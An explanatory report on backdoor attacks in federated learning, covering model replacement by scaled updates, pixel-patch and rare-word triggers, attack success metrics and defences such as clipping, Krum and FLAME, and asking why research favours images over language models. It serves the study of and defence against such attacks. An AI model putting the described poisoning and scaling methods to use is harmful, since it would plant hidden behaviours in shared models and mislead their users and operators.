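# Backdoor attacks in federated learning: why research has concentrated on image tasks, and what changes with language models

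## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and how is it measured?

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners' machines, such as phones or the computers of several hospitals, are called clients. A central server sends them the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server combines the results. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's keyboard app, Gboard, was among the company's earliest adopters of the method. Gboard uses it for next-word suggestion, among other things. What people type on their phones reads quite differently from text on the open web, which makes it useful for training, but it is also private, which is a good reason to keep it on their phones.

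A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. In the first, a phone keyboard's suggestions are as good as before for nearly everything a user types, but after the phrase "search online using" it suggests "Bing", because an attacker who controlled a few of the phones trained the model to do so. In the second, an image classifier sorts photographs correctly, except that it labels any car with a racing stripe as a bird. The phrase and the stripe are called triggers, and "Bing" and "bird" are the targets.

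A backdoor changes the model itself but leaves its everyday performance alone. It differs from sabotage, which lowers the model's overall accuracy enough that people will notice, and from an adversarial example, which is an input crafted to fool an ordinary finished model.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name "federated learning" and the standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg). One round works as follows.

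1. The server picks a random set of clients, $S_t$, and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$ (the numbers that training adjusts).
2. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and ends up with slightly different weights.
3. The client subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has. The difference, $\Delta_t^k$, is its update, and it sends this to the server.
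4. The server averages the updates, giving more say to clients with more examples, and adds the average to the old weights.

In the notation of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With $\eta = 1$ this comes to the same thing as averaging the clients' models directly, which is how McMahan and colleagues wrote it.

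The clients' data are non-IID, meaning that one user's examples do not look like a random sample of everyone's. Honest clients' updates therefore differ quite a lot, and averaging evens out these differences while also diluting the attacker's update.

For example, suppose a round has ten clients with equally many examples, $\eta = 1$, and one of the model's weights is currently 0.50. The attacker's local training moves its copy of the weight to 1.50, the value at which the backdoor works, so its update is +1.00. The model is already well trained, and the other nine clients leave the weight unchanged. The server averages the ten updates and adds the result, 0.10, to the weight, so the new value is 0.60 and only a tenth of the attacker's change remains.

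The attacker can multiply its update by ten. If it sends +10.00 instead of +1.00, the average is +1.00 and the weight reaches 1.50 in one round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement, since the attacker does the same for every weight at once and replaces the shared model with its own. The match is only approximate when the honest clients are also changing the weight. If their nine updates add up to −0.20, the weight ends at 1.48. An attacker who knew that sum could send +10.20 and reach 1.50 exactly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved the general result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), showing that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, a single participant who knows the other updates can force any outcome. A real attacker does not know the other updates, but near the end of training they are small and tend to cancel.

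With unequal datasets, the factor is the round's total number of examples divided by $\eta n_k$, so when $\eta = 1$ an attacker holding a twentieth of the examples has to multiply by 20. Published factors may not be directly comparable, because notation differs between papers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divide by the total number of participants rather than the number selected each round. Their image experiment had 100 participants, with ten selected per round and $\eta = 1$, so the factor was 100 rather than 10.

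Backdoors fade because honest training continues between the attacker's turns, and the attacker cannot choose when the server selects it. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic phone deployment has ten million clients or more, of which the server picks perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round, so a single phone can expect a turn once in 10,000 rounds at best. Suppose honest training pulls our weight towards 0.50 and closes a fifth of the gap each round. The weight falls from 1.50 to 1.30, then to 1.14, and is about 0.61 after ten rounds. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar one-weight account, in which any honest update to the weight may erase the attacker's value, so the chance that the value survives shrinks with every round. A weight that honest training never changed would stay at 1.50.

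### Kinds of poisoning and kinds of trigger

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples on the clients it controls, and the software on those clients trains and sends updates as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the local training or the update itself, so it can, for instance, multiply the update by ten.

The two opening examples show the difference between data poisoning and model poisoning. For the striped cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues mixed 20 photographs falsely labeled "bird" into each training batch of 64, which is data poisoning. They then trained with a lower learning rate than the honest clients used and scaled up the result, which is model poisoning because it requires control of the client's software. For the keyboard, they replaced the end of each 64-word training sequence with the trigger phrase followed by the chosen word. Ordinary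 training scores the model's guess at every word of the sequence, but the attacker scored only the last one, which again required changing the training code. Sun and colleagues use "backdoor attack" only for model poisoning, while the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* (2023) applies the term to both. The broader sense is more useful for comparing studies.

Some backdoors have an artificial trigger, which someone must add to the input, typically a small pattern of pixels in one corner of an image. The attacker then needs access both to training and to the image when the model is used. A semantic backdoor responds to something that can occur in an unaltered input, like the racing stripe or the typed phrase, so an innocent user can set it off. An attacker who wants to keep control can choose a feature that other people are unlikely to show, such as the special hat that Bagdasaryan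 and colleagues mention. The survey places the distinction between semantic and artificial triggers under data poisoning, but an attacker can also plant either kind with scaled updates.

Studies also differ in whether honest clients hold examples of the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged their image data so that only the attacker had photographs with the chosen feature. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, so those clients train against the backdoor whenever the server selects them. The second set-up makes the attack harder, and this difference alone can make a comparison between two studies misleading.

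### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and durability

A successful backdoor has to do its job and stay out of sight, so researchers report at least two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model $f$ gets right. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target $\tau$:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|} \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in \tilde{D} : f(x) = \tau\}|}{|\tilde{D}|}$$

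Here $D$ is a set of ordinary inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$, and $\tilde{D}$ is a set of inputs that contain the trigger. If the test set has 200 photographs of striped cars and the model labels 170 of them "bird", the ASR is 85%. Many papers call the ASR "backdoor accuracy" and clean accuracy "main task accuracy".

ASR depends heavily on what goes into $\tilde{D}$. If the target label is "bird" and the test stamps a pixel pattern on every picture in a set with ten equally common classes, including birds, a clean model will already show an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the pictures are birds. The number of independent test inputs can also be tiny. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, contained 21 cars with racing stripes. The attacker trained on 18 of them, and the test measured ASR on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions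 of the other three.

Durability measures how long a backdoor lasts, which neither number captures. It is the number of rounds a backdoor stays above a stated ASR after the attacker stops taking part. The *Neurotoxin* paper by Zhang and colleagues calls this the lifespan and sets the threshold at 50%, but its wording and formula do not quite agree. In the wording, the lifespan ends the first time the backdoor's accuracy drops below the threshold, while the formula uses the last time it is above. The two differ by a single step if the accuracy only declines, but can be far apart if it dips and then recovers. Comparing durability figures therefore requires knowing both the threshold and which rule the experimenters applied.

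### The standard defences

Most defences change how the server combines updates. In norm clipping, the simplest of these, the server shrinks any update whose length (norm) exceeds a limit $M$ down to that limit. In the ten-client example, with one weight and a limit of 2, the attacker's +10.00 becomes +2.00 and moves the average by 0.20.

Defenses that add noise usually clip updates first. As *Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes it, the server adds small random numbers to the combined model to try to blur what remains of the attacker's contribution. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy. Full differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one participant can affect the result, and it normally requires much more noise.

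Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that keeps only one update. For $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, it sums the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest sum. With ten clients and up to two attackers, it uses six neighbours. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the smallest sums, so Krum is the case $m = 1$. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, but count one more neighbour than the original.

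The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' updates for each weight separately. If nine clients send zero and one sends ten, the result is zero. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it along with the related trimmed mean, which drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.

Clustering defences group the clients' models by similarity before the server averages them. *FLAME* (2021) looks for a cluster that contains more than half of the models, keeps it, and treats the rest as noise. This makes sense only if most clients are honest and their models resemble one another more than they resemble the attackers' models.

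Krum and the median were designed to ensure that training still converges on a good model despite Byzantine failures, in which some machines send arbitrary values. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a backdoor, since a model with a backdoor can still perform well otherwise. Krum, the median and clustering also compare individual updates, which the server cannot see under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum.

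### Terms for language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, that the rest of the network uses in its computations. Training adjusts these numbers like any other weights. With 50,000 tokens and 200 numbers per token, the embedding table alone has ten million entries.

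In next-word prediction, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a keyboard shows the user the top few. This is classification, as with the photographs, but with far more classes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a dictionary of the 50,000 most frequent words in their data, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten labels. Clean accuracy also has to be judged differently, because many words can sensibly follow a phrase like "I went to the". The same researchers put the best accuracy one can generally expect on word prediction at about 20%, which would be very poor for an image classifier.

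Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, usually trains the model to predict tokens in a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model much more briefly on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Federated learning can be used for fine-tuning. The only difference is that the starting point in the averaging formula, $w_0$, is a pretrained model instead of a set of random numbers. Clients may then adjust all of the weights or, with methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), only some small matrices added to the frozen original.

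## How uneven is the research between images and text?

Most studies of backdoors in federated learning use image classifiers, although the first study also used a language model. Three surveys published between 2023 and 2025 list the applications researchers tested each attack on. Image classification appears in 81% to 100% of the entries, depending on the survey, and language appears in 22% to 33%.

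### The first study used both

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran their main attacks on photographs and text. Their image model was a small ResNet, a common type of image network, with 2.7 million weights. Their text model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, with 10 million weights. They trained it on one month of public Reddit posts to predict the next word.

The text experiment was much closer to a real deployment. The researchers treated each Reddit user with 150 to 500 posts as a client, which gave them 83,293 clients with an average of 247 posts each. The data differed between clients because different people had written the posts. The image experiment had only 100 clients, and the researchers had to make the data uneven artificially by giving each client a random mix of the ten classes.

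Model replacement immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% on both images and text when the server selected a single malicious client in a single round. Data poisoning alone failed in the same test.

The researchers then gave the attacker more clients and averaged the ASR over 100 rounds. In the word-prediction task, with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers using model replacement were enough to reach a 50% ASR. That figure is the same in the paper's introduction and results section, but the number needed with data poisoning alone is 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in the results. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer attackers, depending on which figure is right. On images, it needed 20 times fewer, since controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

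Model replacement's larger advantage over data poisoning on text could come entirely from the number of clients the server selected per round, which was 100 for text and only ten for images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that data poisoning gets much weaker as that number rises, whereas model replacement does not depend on it. The experiment therefore does not show that language models are especially exposed to model poisoning.

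One difference is harder to explain by the size of the rounds. After a single attack, the ASR on images dropped and later climbed again, while the ASR on text showed no such drop. The first paper therefore already contained a hint that a backdoor may behave differently in a language model than in an image classifier.

### What later papers tested

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2020, appears in all three surveys. The attacker splits one trigger into parts and gives each malicious client a different part to train on. An input with the whole trigger then activates the backdoor, even though no client trained on all of it. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL*, the attack success rate was below 5% without scaled updates and close to 100% with a well-chosen scaling factor. The survey lists image classification as the attack's only application.

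Research on defences has also concentrated on images. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) proposed having randomly chosen clients check the shared model after each round. Each client uses its own data to compare the new model's errors in each class with those of earlier models, and votes to reject the new model if the errors have shifted more than expected. Since the clients inspect only the combined model, the method works with secure aggregation. It detected up to 100% of attacks, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

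Andreina and colleagues designed their defence to stop the semantic backdoor from the 2018 paper, which had an image version and a text version. They tested the defence only against the image version, using CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. It is not obvious how their check would work for word prediction on a keyboard. A client with a few hundred posts has probably never used most of the 50,000 words in the dictionary, so it could not measure the model's errors on them.

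A more recent attack shows how this choice of tasks limits comparisons. In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker uses its own data to build a simulation of the federated system. It finds a good attack in the simulation through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then carries it out on the real system. The researchers stopped all attacks after round 100. At round 300, their backdoor still had an ASR of about 80%, while three earlier attacks, including those from the 2018 paper and *Neurotoxin*, had fallen below 40%.

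Both of those earlier attacks had also worked on language models. The new comparison used only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so it does not show which attack would last longest in a next-word predictor. The researchers also divided the images among the clients at random, so every client had much the same kind of data. That makes the attacker's job easier, because its own data are then representative of everyone else's. One phone user's messages would be much less representative of what other people type.

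Some researchers did keep testing text. *Attack of the Tails* covered both kinds of data, and *Neurotoxin* used four text tasks out of ten.

### A count from three surveys

A few examples could be unrepresentative, so it helps to count the attacks and defences listed in three surveys: *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL*, *Overview of backdoor attacks and defense in federated learning* (Chen and Qu, 2024) and *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025). All three have a table of attacks with a column for applications, and the two later surveys have a similar table of defences.

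The totals below are this report's own count from the surveys' tables. An entry counts under images if its applications include image classification, and under text if they include natural language processing or sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Many entries count under both.

| Table | Entries | Images | Text | Both | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* | 16 | 13 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
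| Attacks, Chen and Qu | 23 | 21 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Attacks, Li and colleagues | 21 | 21 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Defences, Chen and Qu | 31 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Defences, Li and colleagues | 19 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The imbalance is much the same for attacks and defences, with just one text-only example of each. The attack, by Yoo and Kwak (2022), uses rare words as triggers. The defence is Fed-FA, from 2023.

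More surprisingly, text attacks became rarer in Chen and Qu's table as the field grew. Five of the 15 attacks up to 2022 used text, but none of the eight from 2023 did.

The surveys cover many of the same papers, so adding up their rows would count some papers more than once. Across all three tables, only eight different papers tried an attack on text. Three of them concern vertical federated learning, in which the participants, such as a bank and a shop with customers in common, hold different information about the same people. The other five are the 2018 paper; *Attack of the Tails*; Yoo and Kwak's paper; *Neurotoxin*; and the paper on Anticipate, an attack in which the malicious client predicts how other clients will change the model over the next few rounds. All five date from 2022 or earlier.

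There are several reasons not to lean on the exact percentages:

- An entry shows only that researchers tried at least one task of that kind. *Neurotoxin*, with four text tasks, counts the same as a paper with one.
- Some papers appear twice. The 2018 paper has two rows in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL*, and merging them would leave 12 papers with images and four with text, out of 15.
- The surveys disagree about individual papers. Chen and Qu list only images for FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, while Li and colleagues list images and text.
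- The surveyors chose which papers to include. Yoo and Kwak's attack is missing from the 2025 attack table, which is why that table has no text-only attack.

Errors of this kind could change a percentage by several points but are unlikely to reverse the result. Text would appear as often as images in Chen and Qu's attack table only if the surveyors had overlooked text experiments in 16 of the 23 entries.

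### What researchers say about the gap

Surveys also note the imbalance, though they describe it in different ways. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* says, in a passage on "limited applicable domains", that most work has dealt with image classification and next-word prediction. The passage cites four papers for images and only one for next-word prediction, the 2018 paper, although its wording gives the two equal weight. It also warns that existing attacks may not transfer directly to other domains, because the data are different in nature.

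Li and colleagues say more directly that research on applications such as language and speech recognition "remains limited", and they suggest adapting existing attacks on centrally trained models.

Li and colleagues find the same pattern in watermarking, a harmless use of backdoors. A model's owner plants a backdoor and can later prove ownership by showing that the model responds to the secret trigger. They write that watermarks planted by the server have mostly been for image classifiers, and that nobody has extended them to other tasks. In one such method, WAFFLE, the server makes its own trigger images from random patterns on a noisy background. Li and colleagues note that suitable trigger texts are hard to construct without knowing anything about the clients' data.

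Defences for centralised training have also focused mainly on images. In a later version of their 2018 paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that one such defence, Neural Cleanse, worked only against pixel patterns in image classifiers with few classes. Their own backdoors included ordinary sentences, and their word predictor had thousands of possible outputs.

### The contrast with real uses

The concentration on images looks odd given that Gboard uses federated learning for a language task, next-word suggestion. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered word prediction a reasonable proxy for other language tasks, such as translation and summarisation.

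Like text, tabular and sensor data get too little attention. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* gives two main examples of realistic attack scenarios: a model that predicts patients' outcomes from medical records and one that detects fraudulent bank transactions. It also lists traffic flow, equipment failures, credit risk and customer demand. Most of these would use tables of numbers or sensor readings rather than photographs. Yet in the attack table by Li and colleagues, all 21 entries include image classification and only five include predictive analytics.

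Research doesn't have to mirror deployment. The imbalance would be mostly harmless if results on images carried over to language models, since nobody would have to repeat every experiment on text. There is some evidence that they don't carry over, but it is weak, partly because text has been studied less.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in FL* compares two papers, each with one malicious client in ten. On images, the attack success rate stayed below 75% under most defences. On text, Yoo and Kwak's attacks easily exceeded 95% under most defences. The survey suggests that backdoors in language models may be harder to detect. That may be true, but the two figures come from different research groups, and the attacks differed as well as the kind of data. A single study that ran the same attacks and defences on both images and text would be stronger evidence.

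### Have language-model papers narrowed the gap?

The surveys are not enough to determine how uneven the research is between images and text. Li and colleagues finished revising theirs in April 2025, so it doesn't cover later work on fine-tuning large language models with federated learning.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of that work, and its experiments are all on text. The researchers tested a new defence on three language models of roughly seven billion weights each, using five attacks and four different goals for the attacker. These 60 combinations are a lot of evidence for one workshop paper, but the researchers still describe the effect of backdoor attacks on federated fine-tuning as "underexplored".

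One paper can't show whether research on text is catching up with research on images. That would take a new count of image and text papers from 2025 and 2026. But more papers on language models might not make the two bodies of research easier to compare. In *FedGraph*, for example, Chen and colleagues took all five of their attacks from existing work on data poisoning and adapted them to federated learning. They did not include DBA, *Neurotoxin* or the edge-case attack from *Attack of the Tails*, the attacks that image researchers have spent years trying to stop. The defences overlap somewhat, since one of the two rival defences they tested was FLAME, which both later surveys list under images and text.

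The number of methods tried on both images and text is a better measure of progress. With duplicates removed, the three surveys list seven papers that tested an attack on both, and seven defences applied to both (counting FoolsGold, on which the surveys disagree). *FedGraph* adds a defence tested only on text, so it changes neither count.

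## Why did researchers settle on image tasks?

Researchers probably settled on image tasks mainly because earlier studies had used them, and a new result means more when readers can compare it with old ones. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers report which data they used but seldom explain why, so testing an explanation mostly means checking its other implications.

### The pixel patch came first

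The usual image trigger, a small patch of pixels, goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They were worried that a cloud company paid to train a model could return one with a backdoor, and were not thinking about federated learning. They built such models by data poisoning, adding copies of some training images with the trigger inserted and the label changed.

The first experiment in BadNets used the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The researchers tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, the model gave the chosen wrong digit for more than 99.9% of triggered images, while its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then trained a model to read stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. This worked on more than 90% of the test images,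 and also on a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it.

Gu and colleagues used MNIST, which they described as a "toy" benchmark, to learn how backdoors behave, not because a digit recogniser was a likely target. Researchers were still testing federated attacks on MNIST in 2023.

Some researchers give comparability as their reason. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on semantic backdoors, which they considered strictly more powerful than pixel patterns, but they also tested a pixel pattern "to compare with prior work". For CIFAR-10, Andreina and colleagues used the same number of clients, number selected per round, learning rate and way of dividing the images as the 2018 paper. They also reused one of its backdoors, which makes the model label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Keeping the set-up the same is sensible because any difference in results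 must then come from the defence.

In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) wanted to compare their text attack with earlier ones, but as far as they knew, nobody had studied targeted backdoors with artificial triggers in federated language models. So they adapted three attacks from image research. For the distributed backdoor attack, they gave each malicious client different trigger words instead of different pieces of a patch. With their version of model replacement, the model never learned either the main task or the backdoor. They suggest that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, may be more sensitive to scaled weights. They may be right, but a reader can't easily tell whether the attack works poorly on text or was poorly adapted. Researchers who stay with images avoid this problem because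 they don't have to adapt the earlier attacks to text.

One objection to inheritance as an explanation is that the 2018 paper tested both images and text, so later researchers could just as well have inherited its text experiments.

One reason is that federated learning research already leaned towards images. *LEAF* (Caldas, Duddu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the datasets used in the field. As examples, it cites seven papers that artificially divided MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures or CIFAR-10, and four that used public text from Reddit or Shakespeare. Three papers are in both groups. These are only examples, but they suggest a milder imbalance than the one in backdoor research. Someone who started on federated backdoors in 2019 would have found image baselines in both federated learning and backdoor research.

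### Is a trigger easier to make for images?

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual formula for adding a patch to an image:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ is the pattern, and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. For a one-pixel trigger, the mask contains a single 1, and the other 783 pixels of a 28 × 28 MNIST image stay the same. The same mask and pattern work for every image in the dataset.

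Researchers can also easily measure how much a trigger changes an image. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one black pixel white moves the image a distance of 1, and adding a white 3 × 3 patch to a black background moves it $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Researchers can use this distance to compare triggers and limit the size of the change, though it doesn't perfectly match what people notice. Brightening all 784 pixels by 1/28 also moves the image a distance of 1, but looks nothing like a white dot.

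Text has no equally natural measure of how noticeable a change is. Researchers can count the inserted words, but a single strange word may stand out more than a whole ordinary sentence.

Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *SDBA* that text research is scarce mainly because text lacks "intuitive visual patterns". They say this forces attackers to rely on varied sentence structures or styles.

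Yoo and Kwak's experiments count against this. Their triggers were "cf", "mn" and "bb", which rarely occur as words in normal writing. In one experiment, Yoo and Kwak inserted one trigger at a random place in sentences from film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. When 0.5% of clients were malicious, the final ASR was 98% to 99%.

With only 100 clients, 0.5% would be half a client, so the researchers fixed how often an attacker took part. If the server selects $m$ clients per round and a fraction $\epsilon$ of all clients are malicious, an attacker should be selected about once every $1/(\epsilon m)$ rounds. With $m = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.005$, that is once every 20 rounds. They also tried 0.1%, or once every 100 rounds. After 200 rounds at that rate, the attacker had taken part only about twice, but the attack success rate was still above 90%.

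A rare word such as "cf" works much like the bright pixel in *BadNets*, because hardly any normal sentence contains it. Gu and colleagues put the pixel in the bottom right corner because that corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no normal digit would set off the backdoor by accident.

The explanation doesn't fit Choe and colleagues' own experiments. One of their triggers for film reviews is the sentence "I watched this movie last weekend", which is a fixed string of words. Attackers can use grammar or style as a trigger to make detection harder, but they don't have to.

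Text is more convenient than images for semantic backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to search CIFAR-10 for suitable photographs and found only 12 to 30 for each backdoor. For word prediction, they wrote a phrase and put it into 1,000 training sentences per attacker.

Images have two smaller advantages besides the distance measure. A patch can usually be used on another image model unchanged, whereas Yoo and Kwak had to pick new trigger words when they switched language models, because the second model divided text into tokens differently. Readers can also see a patch at a glance in a printed figure, which may be what Choe and colleagues mean by "intuitive". That makes image papers easier to illustrate, but it doesn't explain why text attacks would be hard to study.

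### Are text experiments too expensive?

The published set-ups don't show a simple divide between cheap image experiments and expensive text experiments.

| Experiment | Data | Model | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Images | ResNet, 2.7 million weights | Four Titan X |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Text | LSTM, 10 million weights | The same four |
| Andreina and colleagues | Images | ResNet | One RTX 2070 |
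| Yoo and Kwak | Text | DistilBERT and BART | Four RTX 3090 |
| Choe and colleagues | Text | LSTM, 10 million; GPT-2, 124 million; T5, 220 million | One RTX 3090 |

DistilBERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5 are all pretrained transformers, and small ones by current standards.

The 2018 paper allows the most direct comparison, because the same people ran both tasks on the same computer. One pass over a client's data took 0.2 seconds for images and 0.1 seconds for text, even though the text model had almost four times as many weights. The researchers trained clients one after another, and each honest client made two passes. A round of training therefore took roughly 10 × 2 × 0.2 = 4 seconds for images, with 10 clients, and 100 × 2 × 0.1 = 20 seconds for text, with 100 clients, ignoring loading times and the attacker's extra passes.

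Each round took five times as long for text as for images, but only because the server selected ten times as many clients. With equal numbers of clients, a text round would have taken half as long as an image round. The difference could still matter over a full training run. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that both tasks usually converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds. At these speeds, 10,000 rounds would take about 11 hours for images and 56 hours for text.

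Experiments with small transformers also took little computing. Yoo and Kwak report about 25 minutes per trial for the film reviews and 30 minutes for a set of newsgroup posts. They ran ten trials for each film-review setting, which comes to a little over four hours on four good graphics cards. That is an ordinary amount of computing for a machine-learning paper.

The computation required becomes a better explanation as the models grow. Choe and colleagues tested six defences on their LSTM but only two on GPT-2. They left out Multi-Krum and FLAME because comparing every pair of clients' updates would have taken too much computation.

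The obstacle may have been memory or software rather than the comparisons themselves. Ten clients make 45 pairs, and with 124 million weights that means about 5.6 billion subtractions per round, which a card like theirs should manage in under a second. Yoo and Kwak did run Multi-Krum on a transformer, and it made training take 1.8 times as long. The coordinate-wise median took four to five times as long as plain averaging, even though they applied it only to the embeddings.

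The language models people now want to protect, such as one with seven billion weights, can have about 2,600 times as many weights as the ResNet in the 2018 paper. A lab with one graphics card may well stick to CIFAR-10 today for that reason. But model size can't explain why researchers neglected the LSTM, which was available from the beginning and ran on the same computer as the image model.

### Is it easier to divide images among clients?

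Most public datasets come as a single collection, so researchers who simulate federated learning have to divide the examples among simulated clients. Dividing them at random would make the clients too similar. Researchers usually set the shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to 1.

*FedNLP* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Suppose we have equal numbers of cat, dog and bird photographs and want to give each client ten.

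1. Write down the overall proportions of the classes, $p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, and choose a positive number $\alpha$.
2. For the first client, draw three shares $q$ from the distribution $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$. Say they come out as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
3. Pick ten photographs at random according to these shares, and remove them from the collection. The client might get seven cats, two dogs and one bird.
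4. Draw new shares for the next client, and carry on until every client has its photographs.

The number $\alpha$ controls how different the clients are. If a class makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the whole collection, its share varies between clients with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{\alpha + 1}}$$

With $\alpha = 100$, the standard deviation is about 0.05, so most clients draw a share of cats between 29% and 38%. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 0.33, and many clients have almost no cats or almost only cats. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class.

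This is convenient because a researcher can take any labelled dataset, run the same experiment with several values of $\alpha$, and see whether an attack or a defence depends on how similar the clients are. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$ for CIFAR-10, and Andreina and colleagues later used the same value.

But the procedure only needs labels, whether for pictures or sentences. Yoo and Kwak divided newsgroup posts by topic in this way, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 5 and 10. Lin and colleagues point out that the method doesn't work for tasks without classes, such as summarising an article. They solve this with an extra step that isn't difficult. They use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then group similar lists and treat the groups as classes.

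For a lot of text, nobody needs to simulate the division at all, because the authors already provide it. Caldas and colleagues released six datasets for federated learning in 2018, and three of them are text:

- tweets from 660,120 Twitter users
- comments from 1,660,820 Reddit users
- the lines of 1,129 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays

Two other datasets contain images, one of handwriting divided by writer and one of celebrity photographs divided by person. The larger of the two has 9,343 clients. The last dataset is synthetic.

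Dividing text by its real authors is inconvenient. The average Twitter user in the collection has only 2.4 tweets, which is hardly enough to train on, and the average Reddit user has 34 comments. Researchers also have no $\alpha$ with which to adjust how much the data differ from one author to another, just as the differences between Shakespeare's characters are fixed by the plays.

The Dirichlet method gives researchers a reason to prefer labelled data, which may have discouraged work on next-word prediction, but it gives them no reason to choose photographs over labelled film reviews.

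### Were the tools missing?

Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2021 that they knew of no general benchmark for federated learning on language tasks. Their framework, FedNLP, connected the standard federated algorithms to pretrained transformers. Its tasks were classifying texts, labelling words within a text, answering questions, and turning one text into another. Yoo and Kwak used FedNLP for all their experiments.

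Missing tools don't seem to have been the main obstacle, though. If they had been, text should have caught up after 2021, but it didn't at first. Chen and Qu's survey lists no text attacks from 2023. Some tools had also existed earlier. The LEAF datasets came out more than two years before FedNLP, and *Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) describes LEAF as one of the earliest and most popular benchmarking frameworks in the field.

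*BaFFLe* is an even clearer counterexample. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had built their word predictor from public code and data. For *BaFFLe*, Andreina and colleagues based their software on the public code from the Bagdasaryan paper, so they almost certainly had a text task to try, but they still tested only images.

A more likely reason is that their class-by-class check doesn't suit word prediction, so the method may have decided the task.

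### Did the text researchers work elsewhere?

Another possible reason is that most research on text backdoors was done outside federated learning. Yoo and Kwak took their basic method and trigger words from two papers on centralised training, published at computational linguistics conferences in 2020 and 2021. Both papers showed that a backdoor in a pretrained language model can survive later fine-tuning.

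Ideas also seem to have reached federated learning more slowly from text than from images. Researchers applied the pixel patch from *BadNets* to federated learning in about a year. The rare-word trigger took about two years, and Yoo and Kwak believed they were the first to apply it there. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with few people reading both literatures.

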